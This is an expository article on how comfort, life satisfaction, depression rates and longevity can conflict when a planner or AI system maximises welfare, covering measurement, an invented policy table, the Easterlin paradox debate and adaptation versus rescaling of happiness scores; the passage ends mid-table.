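# Trade-offs between comfort, happiness and longevity when welfare is maximised

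## The four goals and an example of their conflict

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it consists of, and economists and statisticians disagree about how to measure it. Governments mostly approach it through a few goals that hardly anyone opposes: people should be materially comfortable, happy, free of depression and long-lived. A planner, or an AI system doing a planner's work, might receive all of these as one instruction to make people's lives go as well as possible. That instruction is clear enough while every goal improves at once, but becomes unclear when one can improve only if another gets worse.

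For much of the twentieth century, national income was the main official measure of progress. In 2009 a commission under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statistical offices also ask people how their lives were going. Close to 90% of the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected data on life satisfaction by 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

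### What the goals are and how statisticians measure them

Material comfort is what income and goods provide. It is usually measured by real (price-adjusted) income or consumption per person. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that ranks countries, uses gross domestic product (GDP) per person, converted into a unit that buys roughly the same amount everywhere. It takes the natural logarithm of this figure because that fits the data significantly better. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 counts as much as a rise from $40,000 to $80,000. GDP per person is only a rough guide to how households live, because it includes investment and government spending and, as an average, does not show how income is distributed. The OECD therefore recommends that surveys also record household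 income, consumption, material deprivation and housing quality.

"Happiness" covers two different things, one of which is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their own life. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Respondents are meant to give a considered judgement rather than report their mood. The World Happiness Report uses a similar measure, the Cantril ladder, in which people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst possible at 0, and say where they stand. In the 2026 ranking, national averages range from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan.

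Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels from moment to moment. Surveyors usually ask about yesterday, because people recall a single day better than a month. In the OECD version, respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much of the day they felt happy, calm or joyful, and how much of it they felt worried, sad, angry, tired or stressed. The average of the good ratings, which also cover smiling and laughing, minus the average of the bad ones gives an "affect balance" between −10 and +10. Because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A more exact method is the time-use diary, in which people rate each activity of the day from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).

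Helliwell and colleagues find that GDP per person and healthy life expectancy predict a country's average score on the ladder, but not how often its people report positive emotions. Having someone to count on and feeling free to choose what to do with one's life predict both. A planner told to "make people happier" could therefore choose different policies depending on whether happiness means a higher ladder score or more frequent positive emotions.

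The depression rate is the share of people who meet the criteria for depression within a stated period. The OECD's *Trends and patterns in mental ill health* describes major depression as involving a depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure for most of every day, for at least two weeks. In the chapter's modelled estimates for 2023, 4.2% of people in the European Union had some kind of depressive disorder and 3.1% had major depression.

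Such figures depend heavily on the instrument, and the OECD's *Measuring population mental health* compares the main ones:

- In a structured interview, a trained interviewer works through scripted questions based on the diagnostic criteria, often covering the past 12 months. This is the most accurate survey method and the most laborious.
- A screening questionnaire asks how often a person has had certain symptoms lately. The common PHQ-9 has nine questions about the past two weeks and a maximum score of 27, and researchers often count a score of 10 or more as probable depression. Its designers wanted to miss few real cases, so it tends to overstate the rate.
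- A question about past diagnoses picks up only people who saw a professional and received a diagnosis, so it tends to understate the rate.

In Canada and South Korea, the screening questionnaires produced higher rates than the structured interviews, even though the questionnaires covered two weeks and the interviews covered a year, which should catch more cases. This suggests that the choice of instrument can matter considerably, though the figures came from separate surveys and the United States did not show the same pattern.

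Longevity is length of life, usually measured by life expectancy at birth. The World Bank's *Life expectancy at birth, total (years)* (2024) defines this as the number of years a newborn would live if the death rates prevailing at its birth stayed the same throughout its life. Demographers calculate it from a life table. They apply the current death rate at each age to an imaginary group of newborns until all have died, then divide the total years lived by the size of the group. The result summarises current mortality and does not forecast how long any actual child will live. As Suzuki, Khokhar and Fantom of the World Bank point out, a child born where life expectancy is 75 will probably live longer than that if mortality keeps falling. Life expectancy also doesn't measure the quality of those years. Healthy life expectancy partly accounts for this by discounting time spent in poor health.

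These goals do not include everything people might want from life. Besides life satisfaction and affect, the OECD counts eudaimonia as a component of subjective wellbeing. Eudaimonia is the feeling that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile, and none of the four goals covers it directly.

### How far the goals rise together

A planner often faces no conflict between the goals. Across 155 countries between 2005 and 2025, Helliwell and colleagues find that richer populations with longer healthy lives rate their lives higher. Those two variables and four social ones (support from others, freedom, generosity and perceived corruption) account for about three-quarters of the variation in ratings. They warn that some of the effect attributed to one variable may belong to another, and that happiness also influences the variables, since happier people are likely to live longer. The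 OECD reports more mental ill health among people on low incomes, so depression fits the same broad pattern. Supplying clean water to a poor town that lacks it could plausibly advance all four goals.

The pattern has exceptions, however. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average life evaluations rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41, but negative emotions became more common in every region. In the European Union, the modelled rate of major depression rose from 2.2% in 1990 to 3.1% in 2023, while the region grew richer. The OECD notes that some researchers attribute the rise in recorded mental illness to demographic change and to people's greater readiness to report it.

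A correlation across countries is not enough to decide what a planner should do, because the planner has to choose among the available options. Income and health may be correlated worldwide, yet policies to improve them may still compete for next year's budget. The planner faces a trade-off only when no available option is best, or equal best, on all four goals.

### Four invented policies

Suppose a planner must choose one of four policies for a country. All the figures in the table are invented.

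| Policy (invented) | Yearly income per person | Life expectancy | Average life satisfaction (0–10) | People with depression in any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **$60,000** | 80 years | 7.0 | 8% |
| B | $40,000 | **88 years** | 6.5 | 6% |
| C | $40,000 | 72 years | **7.6** | 7% |
| D | $40,000 | 80 years | 6.8 | **3%** |

Each policy is best on one goal, shown in bold. Choosing D over A would reduce income by $20,000 per person and slightly lower average satisfaction, but 50 fewer people in every 1,000 would have depression in any given year. Choosing B over C would add 16 years to the average life but lower people's ratings of their lives by 1.1 points on average.

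An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For example, D would dominate a policy E that offered $40,000, 80 years, a satisfaction of 6.6 and a depression rate of 5%, because D has the same income and length of life but higher satisfaction and less depression. The planner can reject E without deciding how much any goal matters, as long as more income, longer life, higher satisfaction and less depression all count as improvements. The planner can't reject A, B, C or D this way, because each is better than the other three on one goal and so none is dominated.

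That result depends on the list of goals. If depression is left out, A dominates D, with more income, higher life satisfaction and the same life expectancy. Without life expectancy, D dominates B. Without life satisfaction, both B and D dominate C. Only A remains undominated when its best column is removed, because no other policy matches it on both life expectancy and life satisfaction. A planner who leaves out a goal can therefore reject, for what looks like a purely technical reason, the policy that someone who cared about that goal would have chosen.

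An objective function is the quantity that a designer sets an optimising system to maximise, so it must give every option a number. *Happiness*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes a "wellbeing function" that scores each action open to an AI system by its effects on people, so that the system can compare them. Whoever builds one has to decide, among other things, how to weigh short-run pain against long-run happiness and how much the happiness of future people counts. The instruction "maximise welfare" doesn't specify how to make these decisions, so it can't score the policies in the table or select one. If the planner maximises income instead, the best policy is A. It is B for life expectancy, C for average life satisfaction, and D for the share of people without depression.

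A planner with more than one goal can use an exchange rate, which is how much of one goal the planner treats as equal in value to a unit of another. Suppose the planner cares only about life satisfaction and life expectancy, and adds them up after deciding how many points of satisfaction a year of life is worth. B has 16 more years than C, and C has 1.1 more points than B, so they tie when a year is worth 1.1 ÷ 16, or about 0.07 points. C ranks first at any lower rate, and B ranks first at any higher rate. The planner can't work out from the table whether the rate should be above or below 0.07. Adding is also a crude way to combine the two goals. Some economists instead count in WELLBYs (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year), but they must then decide at what level of satisfaction a further year stops being good for the person.

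The rate could perhaps come from data. Helliwell and colleagues write that life evaluations supply the trade-offs when governments compare competing proposals, and their regression implies a rate. Doubling GDP per person is associated with a ladder score about 0.21 points higher, and one more year of healthy life expectancy with a score 0.035 points higher, so doubling income matches roughly six healthy years. One reason for caution is that these are correlations between national averages. A deeper problem is that the calculation values income and health only by how strongly they are associated with higher ratings among people now alive. A planner who accepts that has already chosen to maximise life satisfaction, and could have adopted C from the start.

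### Three separate questions

People who argue over the table may be arguing about different things, such as what is good for people. Depending on the theory of welfare, the answer is pleasure, satisfied desires, a satisfying life, or a list of goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would object that the table has no column for affect, and that life satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for it.

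Another is how to measure whatever is good. Part of D's apparent advantage over A, 3% against 8%, might come from the method of measurement if the forecasters took D's figure from reported diagnoses and A's from a screening questionnaire. Satisfaction scores have a similar problem. According to the OECD, people give higher answers on average by telephone than face to face, so a difference of 0.2 points between A and D would mean little if the two estimates came from different kinds of survey.

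Better data may not settle how to choose when the measures disagree. Official statisticians can describe a society without making that choice. For example, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe guidelines summarised in IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP* list material living conditions, health and subjective wellbeing as three of ten separate dimensions. A planner, however, has to pick a policy. Two planners could accept the same list of goods and trust every figure in the table, yet one would choose B and the other C because they value a year of life differently. Others may refuse to set exchange rates between the goals and prefer a rule, such as a minimum standard for each. If the rule is that no more than 5% of people may have depression in any year, only D qualifies.

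## Do higher living standards make people happier?

Policy A in the invented example offers $20,000 more income per person than B, C or D. If higher incomes also make people more satisfied with their lives, that is a second reason to choose A. Otherwise, the planner has to value the income for its own sake or for whatever else it buys. Economists have argued about whether higher incomes make people happier since 1974, when Richard Easterlin compared US economic growth with surveys of how happy Americans were.

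His finding, now called the Easterlin paradox, has two parts. At any given time, people with higher incomes report more happiness, as do people in richer countries. Over the long run, however, the growth rates of income and happiness are not significantly related. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends this definition. Income means real GDP per person, and happiness means life satisfaction or the ladder score, not affect. Nearly everyone now accepts the first part, so the argument is about the second.

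The paradox is the claim that countries with fast-growing economies did not gain more happiness than countries with slow-growing ones. It doesn't mean that happiness never rises, as people sometimes assume. O'Connor points out that most countries in the data became happier over long periods. Happiness also usually falls with GDP in a recession and recovers with it, so the paradox doesn't imply that recessions are harmless.

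### How economists test the paradox

Data from a single country can't test the claim. Almost every economy grows over several decades, so wherever happiness also rose, the two will seem to go together even if they are unrelated. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) therefore compare many countries in their working paper *The Easterlin Paradox*. For each country, they fit a straight line through its happiness scores over the years and take the slope, which is the average change in points per year. They also calculate the average growth rate of its GDP per person between the first survey and the last. They then fit a second line across all the countries, relating the change in happiness to the growth rate. The slope of that line is the extra happiness per year that goes with one extra percentage point of growth. For example, if countries growing at 3% typically gained 0.02 points a year and countries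 growing at 2% gained 0.01, the slope would be 0.01. If the paradox holds, this slope should be close to zero.

The series have to be long because of business cycles. In the recession of 2007–2009, Americans' happiness fell to the lowest level on record, then improved as the economy recovered. Someone who had data only from the recovery might conclude that growth makes people happier, because income and happiness rose together, when happiness was returning to its old level. Easterlin and O'Connor attribute the fall to debt. People who lose income in a recession still owe the mortgage they took on when they earned more, so they judge their situation against their old income. Easterlin and O'Connor also cite Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues (2018) for evidence that happiness drops when GDP contracts but does not rise correspondingly when it expands. If that is right, a planner might do more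 for satisfaction by preventing recessions than by raising the average growth rate.

The minimum length for a data series is a matter of judgement. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out countries with less than 12 years of data. When they lowered the minimum to 10 years in the Gallup World Poll, an annual survey that began in 2005, a significant positive relation appeared. They attribute this to short-run movements dominating the result. A sceptic could reply that a finding is not very secure if it depends on a two-year difference in the minimum, especially as the Gallup series they kept average only 14 years.

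The transition countries, which moved from communism to capitalism, raise a related problem. Their economies shrank severely, mostly in the 1990s, and took years to recover, but many of their happiness surveys began only after the worst was over. In their 2022 handbook chapter, also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor count 13 such countries in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Incomes in these 13 grew by 5.1% a year and satisfaction rose by 0.092 points a year, compared with 2.3% and 0.002 points in developed countries. In *Paradox Lost?* (2016), Easterlin argues that mixing recoveries like these with long-run trends makes satisfaction appear to rise faster where incomes grow faster, when the long-run relationship is flat. Among the 13, satisfaction did not rise any faster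 in the countries whose incomes grew faster.

### The evidence on each side

Without the recovering transition countries, Easterlin and O'Connor's working paper gives a slope of 0.001 across 54 countries in the two values surveys, with an average of 28 years of data, and 0.002 across 96 countries in the Gallup poll. Neither differs significantly from zero. O'Connor's 2026 review describes this as support from two data sets covering up to 123 countries, but the Gallup sample of 123 includes the transition countries. With those countries included, the slope is positive and significant in both data sets.

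O'Connor argues that growth does little for happiness in poor countries as well as rich ones, although many people still expect it to help where families lack necessities. Across 71 less developed countries, the slope relating happiness to growth was smaller than across developed ones, and neither slope was significant. In Nigeria, the poorest of the 67 countries with enough data in the values surveys, GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction declined. Satisfaction stagnated in India despite similarly rapid growth, and in Brazil it rose only modestly while GDP more than doubled.

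These cases are hard to interpret one at a time. Satisfaction rose with income in South Africa and Russia, but O'Connor treats both as probable exceptions because of the end of apartheid and of communism. Nigeria also moved from military to civilian rule in those years, in 1999, so it is not obvious why it should be more reliable evidence than the other two.

*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) is one of the best-known challenges to the paradox. Using data from a broader range of countries than earlier work, Stevenson and Wolfers found that richer countries report higher wellbeing, with no level of GDP beyond which the link stops. That is compatible with the paradox, whose first part is that richer countries are happier. Their other main result, that growth within countries goes with rising happiness, contradicts it. They concluded that absolute income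 clearly matters and that relative income matters less. Easterlin and O'Connor object that the data cover too short a period. They write that a 2012 follow-up by Stevenson, Wolfers and Daniel Sacks left out an available wave of the World Values Survey and cut long European series into ten-year pieces, so that business cycles dominated the result.

That objection is much weaker against *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, by Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, which uses only series that run for at least 20 years and include at least 10 surveys. This leaves 118 series from 48 countries, with an average length of 36 years. Happiness rose more where the economy grew faster, with a correlation of 0.28 and a slope of 0.0035 points a year for each percentage point of growth. An earlier study, *The Easterlin Illusion*, by Veenhoven and Vergunst, found almost the same slope using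 199 series from 67 countries, though some of the series were only ten years long.

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, with growth accounting for about 8% of the variation between series. The correlation also depends on which data are included. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven combine surveys that worded the happiness question differently, and when they keep only the 27 series with identical wording, it falls to 0.17. Leaving out Hungary, Poland and Romania has a similar effect. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven also find that happiness fell in Brazil, whereas O'Connor finds a modest rise, so the direction of change in a country can depend on the choice of survey and years.

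In the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard use Gallup data from over 150 countries and take a position between the two camps. Within a country, people with twice the household income score about 0.3 points higher on the ladder, and the gap is similar in rich and poor countries. From 2009 to 2019, national economic growth was associated with rising wellbeing in low- and middle-income countries but not in high-income ones.

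The three economists call the period relatively short, and it began during a global recession, so O'Connor could argue that they measured a recovery. But the rich countries were recovering from the same recession and showed no such relation, so the business cycle can't easily explain the whole pattern. A separate difficulty is that, among rich countries, the link between national income and wellbeing disappears only after the economists control for health and social support. If growth pays for better hospitals, controlling for health removes part of growth's effect on wellbeing.

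### The estimates in one unit

The two camps report their results in different forms, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Both results can be expressed as the gain in happiness, on a 0 to 10 scale, from one extra percentage point of growth a year for a century. For the studies that compare trends, this gain is the slope times 100. For the household figure, growth of 1% a year multiplies income by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, over the century. That is 1.44 doublings, and at 0.3 points per doubling the gain is about 0.43 points. The values surveys run from 1 to 10, which gives nine steps instead of ten, so their results in the table are multiplied by 10/9.

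| Source | What it compares | Gain over a century (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor | Trends in 54 countries, values surveys | 0.11 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor | Trends in 96 countries, Gallup | 0.20 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven | 118 trends in 48 countries | 0.35 |
| Economics Observatory | Richer and poorer households within a country | 0.43 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor | Trends in all 67 countries, values surveys | 0.56 |
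| Easterlin and O'Connor | Trends in 27 transition countries, Gallup | 1.00 |

O'Connor uses the estimate in the last row to argue that growth does little for happiness, remarking that even the largest relationship would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. Yet that estimate is nearly three times the one Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven present as evidence that growth raises happiness. They overstate their result when they write that ordinary growth of 2.2% a year would add a point in 25 years. Their slope implies 2.2 × 0.0035, or 0.0077 points a year, which would add a point in about 130 years.

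The household row needs a different kind of caution, because it is based on the assumption that a rise in everyone's income has the same effect as one household becoming richer than its neighbours. Easterlin rejects this assumption. He argues that people judge their incomes largely by comparison with others, so a rise in everyone's income increases happiness much less than a rise in one household's. The 0.43 is therefore best read as the effect growth would have if comparison made no difference.

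Both sides largely agree on the size of the effect. Most estimates lie between a tenth and a little over half a point per century, on a scale where Finland and Afghanistan are more than six points apart. The two sides disagree more about statistical significance. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven argue that significance tests make no sense here because the countries are not a random sample. They add that their correlations pass the tests anyway, which is doubtful. If each series counts as one observation, a correlation as large as 0.17 across 27 series would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The main result, a correlation of 0.28 across 118 series, has a similar weakness, since several series can come from one country and are not independent. With only 48 independent observations, it would just miss the usual 5% threshold.

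The defenders' result is no more certain. Easterlin and O'Connor report a slope of 0.001 for the values surveys, with a standard error of 0.002. That gives a 95% range of roughly −0.3 to +0.6 points per century, which includes zero, their critics' 0.35 and the household figure of 0.43. The data are therefore consistent with growth having no effect on happiness, but also with it having as large an effect as the critics claim. This supports describing growth and happiness as "not significantly related", but not as "unrelated".

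The deepest disagreement is about whether economic growth caused satisfaction to rise. When Easterlin and O'Connor let each group of countries have its own trend, satisfaction in the 13 recovering countries appears to rise by about 0.135 points a year however fast their economies grew. They conclude that something other than growth was responsible. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven reply that growth is too closely tied to other social changes to be separated from them in this way, and that researchers should not discard the natural experiment provided by the recovery after communism. But their first objection also undermines their own reading, since the rise cannot be credited to growth if the other changes could equally explain it.

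Easterlin also argues that rich countries are happier because of their social policies, not because of growth. The countries that industrialised first, mainly in north-western Europe, were also the first to introduce worker protections and social insurance, which he credits with raising happiness. Countries could adopt such policies before they were rich. Germany began social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and Costa Rica adopted social policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. O'Connor similarly argues that life expectancy rose as sanitation and medical knowledge spread, and did not depend on GDP. Germany and Costa Rica are good evidence that a poor country can start a welfare state, but weaker evidence that income makes no difference to how generous it can later become.

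In the invented example, A's income is 50% higher than D's. That difference corresponds to about 0.18 points of satisfaction on the household gradient, about 0.14 on Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's slope, and between 0.05 and 0.08 on Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred slopes. A's satisfaction is 0.2 points higher than D's, so income might account for nearly all of that gap or only a quarter of it. Even the largest estimate would give about 0.4 points, which is less than C's 0.6-point lead over A, and C has a lower income than A.

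### Satisfaction, affect and meaning

All these estimates concern people's ratings of their lives as a whole. Easterlin and O'Connor prefer such ratings partly because these ratings follow income more closely than affect does. O'Connor suspects that the ladder question, one such rating, makes people think of power and wealth, which would exaggerate the link with GDP. But in Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's data, growth is less strongly related to the ladder than to other measures of happiness.

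The best-known results on affect come from the United States. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey. Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Affect rose too, but levelled off at an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask roughly 33,000 employed adults, at random moments, how they felt right then, and found no such plateau.

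Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with Barbara Mellers to find out why they had disagreed. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) attributes the disagreement partly to the questions they had used. The Gallup survey had asked yes-or-no questions about emotions people had felt the day before, and so many people gave the most favourable answers that the survey could identify the unhappy but could hardly distinguish the happy from the very happy. Killingsworth's app used a continuous scale. Reanalysing his data, the three found a plateau only among roughly the least happy fifth, whose feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped improving. Most other people's feelings kept improving, and among the happiest 30% they improved faster above $100,000 than below it.

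The result matters to a planner who cares about affect, because the average hides the group that extra money helps least. The three researchers suggest that the unhappiness that remains at high incomes may come from things like bereavement or clinical depression, which money does little to relieve. They compared people with different incomes and didn't follow a whole population as it got richer, so their data bear on the first part of the paradox but don't show whether economic growth improves affect.

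Meaning seems to follow a different pattern from life evaluation. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Richer countries tended to score higher on life evaluation and financial security, but several scored lower than poorer countries on meaning and relationships. On an index that combined several aspects of a good life, Indonesia came first and Japan last. One wave of data cannot show whether growth erodes meaning or whether the poorer countries in the sample differ in religion, family life or the way people answer surveys. Still, a planner who judged development by life evaluation alone would rank Japan well above its place on this index.

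### Inequality, trust and safety nets

Easterlin explains the paradox mainly by people comparing themselves with others. People may also get used to what they have. Other researchers look for causes in society and ask under what conditions growth does raise happiness. Most of the evidence below comes from O'Connor's review.

Inequality is the simplest of these causes, since average income can rise while most households gain little. In a study of 46 countries between 1981 and 2012, Malgorzata Mikucka and colleagues (2017) found that happiness was more likely to rise with economic growth where income inequality was stable or falling and where social capital (trust and social ties) did not decline. Shigehiro Oishi and Selin Kesebir (2015) similarly found that growth did not improve happiness where inequality rose.

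Growth may also damage trust. Francesco Sarracino and Giulia Slater report that it lowers trust in countries with high inequality. Sarracino, Stefano Bartolini and others have built this into a theory of "defensive growth", in which the damage leads to further growth because people buy private substitutes for shared things that have deteriorated. Someone who no longer trusts the neighbours might buy an alarm, and someone whose local park has become polluted might pay for a gym. Both purchases add to GDP, though both people may be worse off. Consistent with the theory, the studies O'Connor cites link inequality, distrust and pollution to higher consumption. So far, though, the evidence is largely correlational, and a third factor could explain some of the correlations.

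The evidence on safety nets comes mostly from the histories of particular countries. In China in the 1990s, GDP per person rose dramatically while state support shrank and unemployment grew, and happiness declined. It began to rise after the government adopted policies to improve employment and social protection. In Japan, happiness was roughly stable during the fast growth of the 1980s and began to improve in the 1990s and 2000s, when growth was slower but the safety net was expanding. Easterlin and O'Connor conclude that governments should put full employment and social protection ahead of raising GDP. However, they consider single-country histories like these too weak to establish an effect of growth. Their later comparison of happiness trends across Europe, which also favours safety nets, is stronger evidence.

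The implications of these explanations depend on whether growth causes the damage. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven mention Claude Fischer's suggestion that the decline of family life may have lowered Americans' happiness and so hidden a benefit from growth. If the decline had nothing to do with growth, a government could pursue growth and try to support families separately. If growth itself weakens trust or family life, the government has to count that loss against the higher income. The planner would need to know who receives policy A's higher income, and what people give up to earn it, before crediting it with any gain in satisfaction.

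## What unchanged happiness scores can mean

Average life satisfaction can stay much the same for decades while incomes, schooling and health improve. One explanation is adaptation, in which people's feelings return towards their earlier level as they get used to an improvement. Another is social comparison, in which people judge their lives against those of others who have gained just as much. A third is rescaling, in which people feel better but change what they mean by a given number, so that a life they would once have called an 8 is now a 7 and the survey scores don't show the improvement.

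### One set of answers, three explanations

In an invented country, everyone rates their life 7 out of 10. Over the next ten years everyone's income doubles, which ought to add one point by the standards of the first year. A surveyor then asks people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were ten years ago.

- If people adapted, their satisfaction rose to 8 at first and fell back as they came to expect the higher income. They answer 7. To rate the past, they imagine living on the old income with today's expectations, and answer 6.
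- If people compare themselves with others, each person's own gain adds a point and everyone else's gain takes it away. They answer 7. They imagine having the old income among today's richer neighbours, and answer 6.
- If people rescaled, they feel a point better than they did. But their ideas of the best and worst possible life have both moved up by a point, so they report the old 8 as a 7. They remember the past correctly, and report the old 7 as a 6.

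The surveyor records the same two numbers under comparison, adaptation and rescaling, but people feel better only under rescaling. Doubling just one person's income would help distinguish comparison from adaptation, because that person's rating would rise permanently under comparison but only temporarily under adaptation. Adaptation and rescaling are much harder to tell apart.

In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) set out the difference formally. In slightly simplified notation, c is a person's circumstances and s is the standard they judge them by. Under adaptation or comparison, the rating is f(h(c, s)), where h is how satisfied the person feels and f turns that feeling into a number. Under rescaling, it is f(h(c), s), so a higher standard changes the number but not the feeling. They think both kinds of process probably occur, but say no study has definitively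 separated them.

New Zealand admits some Tongan applicants by visa lottery, and Steven Stillman and colleagues (2015) compared winners who had moved with applicants who had lost. The migrants' incomes had risen substantially, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers on a ten-step ladder from poor to rich. They placed their former position in Tonga about 0.75 steps below their present one. Stillman and colleagues attribute this to rescaling, but the migrants also had richer neighbours, so comparison with them would explain it equally well.

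### What people adapt to

For the best-known study of adaptation, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed only 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' present happiness averaged 4.00 and the comparison group's 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96. As Prati and Senik point out, this was significantly lower than the comparison group's average, although popular accounts often claim that the victims recovered completely. The result was surprising because the victims weren't even less happy. The study had no ratings from before the win or the accident, so it could not show whether anyone's happiness had returned to an earlier level.

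Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, can show this. Much of the evidence comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984.

On average, people seem to adapt completely to marriage. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2003) found that Germans became slightly more satisfied around their wedding and then returned to about their earlier level, though individuals varied widely. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008), using twenty waves of the same German panel survey, could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood or the birth of a child.

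Unemployment is the clearest exception. Clark and colleagues found little sign that men adapted to it. Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their earlier satisfaction, even after finding work again.

People seem to adapt partly to disability. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British panel data that people regain about half of their lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Lucas (2007) found even less recovery in German and British data.

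Evidence is mixed on whether extra income has a lasting effect on satisfaction. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-De New and Robert MacCulloch (2010) followed 7,812 Germans and found that the satisfaction people gained from a higher income faded over the next four years, while the gain from higher job status lasted. But Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and that the difference showed no sign of fading. The prizes had a smaller effect on how happy the winners felt. Because chance decided who won, the Swedish study is better evidence that money caused the difference, but a windfall may affect people differently from a pay rise.

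The size of the first effect matters too. In Prati and Senik's analysis of the German panel for 1985–87, becoming unemployed was associated with a fall of 0.84 points in reported satisfaction that year, and leaving unemployment with a rise of 0.92. Doubling household income was associated with a rise of only about 0.17. On these figures, keeping one person in work preserves about as much satisfaction in the first year as doubling five people's incomes would add, and the benefit of staying in work probably lasts longer.

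O'Connor cites Easterlin's view that people are less likely to adapt to changes in family life and health. The disability results support this, but the marriage results do not.

All these studies rely on ratings, so what looks like adaptation may be rescaling. Someone who answers 6 both before and long after an injury might have lowered their standard for a 6. Prati and Senik describe research in which people with spinal cord injuries came to use a quality-of-life scale quite differently over the five years after the accident, although part of the change may have been in what they valued. But Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer (2019) compared recalled ratings with earlier ones in part of the German data and concluded that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changes after major life events.

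### When other people gain too

Easterlin and O'Connor consider social comparison the main reason for the Easterlin paradox. It can explain why richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time, and also why happiness does not rise over the long run as incomes grow, since nobody becomes richer relative to others when all incomes rise together. Complete adaptation to income could not explain the first finding, because it would leave the rich no happier than the poor.

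David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees paid less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, while those paid more did not become more satisfied. If comparison generally works this way, one person's raise can make others less satisfied without making anyone more satisfied about earning more than others.

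Comparison might also change how people use the happiness scale. Prati and Senik suggest that people may learn from others what the best possible life looks like and so rate their own lives more strictly, without feeling envious or less satisfied. Some of the apparent harm of comparison would then be due to this rescaling.

### How Prati and Senik correct the scores

Prati and Senik ask what the history of American wellbeing would look like if rescaling, rather than adaptation, explained the flat scores. Between 1959 and 2008, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans where they stood on the ladder at the time and where they had stood five years earlier. Prati and Senik assume that people use their current scale for both answers. On that assumption, if people recall a lower position than people reported five years earlier, most of the gap must come from a change in the scale.

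The scale people use to rate their satisfaction can change in two ways. In a shift, people's ideas of the worst and the best possible life move by the same amount. If both rise by 2 points, someone whose satisfaction is 8 on the old scale answers 6. In a stretch, the worst possible life stays where it was but the best moves further away, so each point represents a larger difference in satisfaction. If the scale stretches by 10%, the same person answers 8 ÷ 1.1, or about 7.3.

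Let h be satisfaction measured on the first year's scale, k the shift and d the stretch:

- current rating = (h now − k) ÷ d
- recalled rating = (h then − k) ÷ d − m

Here m is a memory error, the amount by which people remember the past as worse even when the scale has not changed. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

- h now = h then + d × (current rating − recalled rating − m)

To estimate m, Prati and Senik interviewed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, reasoning that people's scales should hardly change in that time. In the second interview, people rated their position two weeks earlier an average of 0.12 points lower than they had rated it at the time. The equations still can't be solved for both k and d, so Prati and Senik run the calculation once with only a shift (d = 1) and once with only a stretch (k = 0).

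For example, Americans' average rating was 6.59 in 1959–63. In 1964–68 it was 6.81, and people recalled their position five years earlier as 5.92. If there was only a shift, satisfaction in 1964–68 was 6.59 + (6.81 − 5.92 − 0.12), or 7.36. If there was only a stretch, d was 6.59 ÷ (5.92 + 0.12), or 1.09, and satisfaction was 6.81 × 1.09, or about 7.43. Either way, satisfaction rose by about 0.8 points, compared with the reported 0.22. The calculation continues from period to period, so the corrections accumulate.

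| Period | Reported rating | Recalled rating, five years earlier | Corrected, shift only | Corrected, stretch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–68 | 6.81 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 7.43 |
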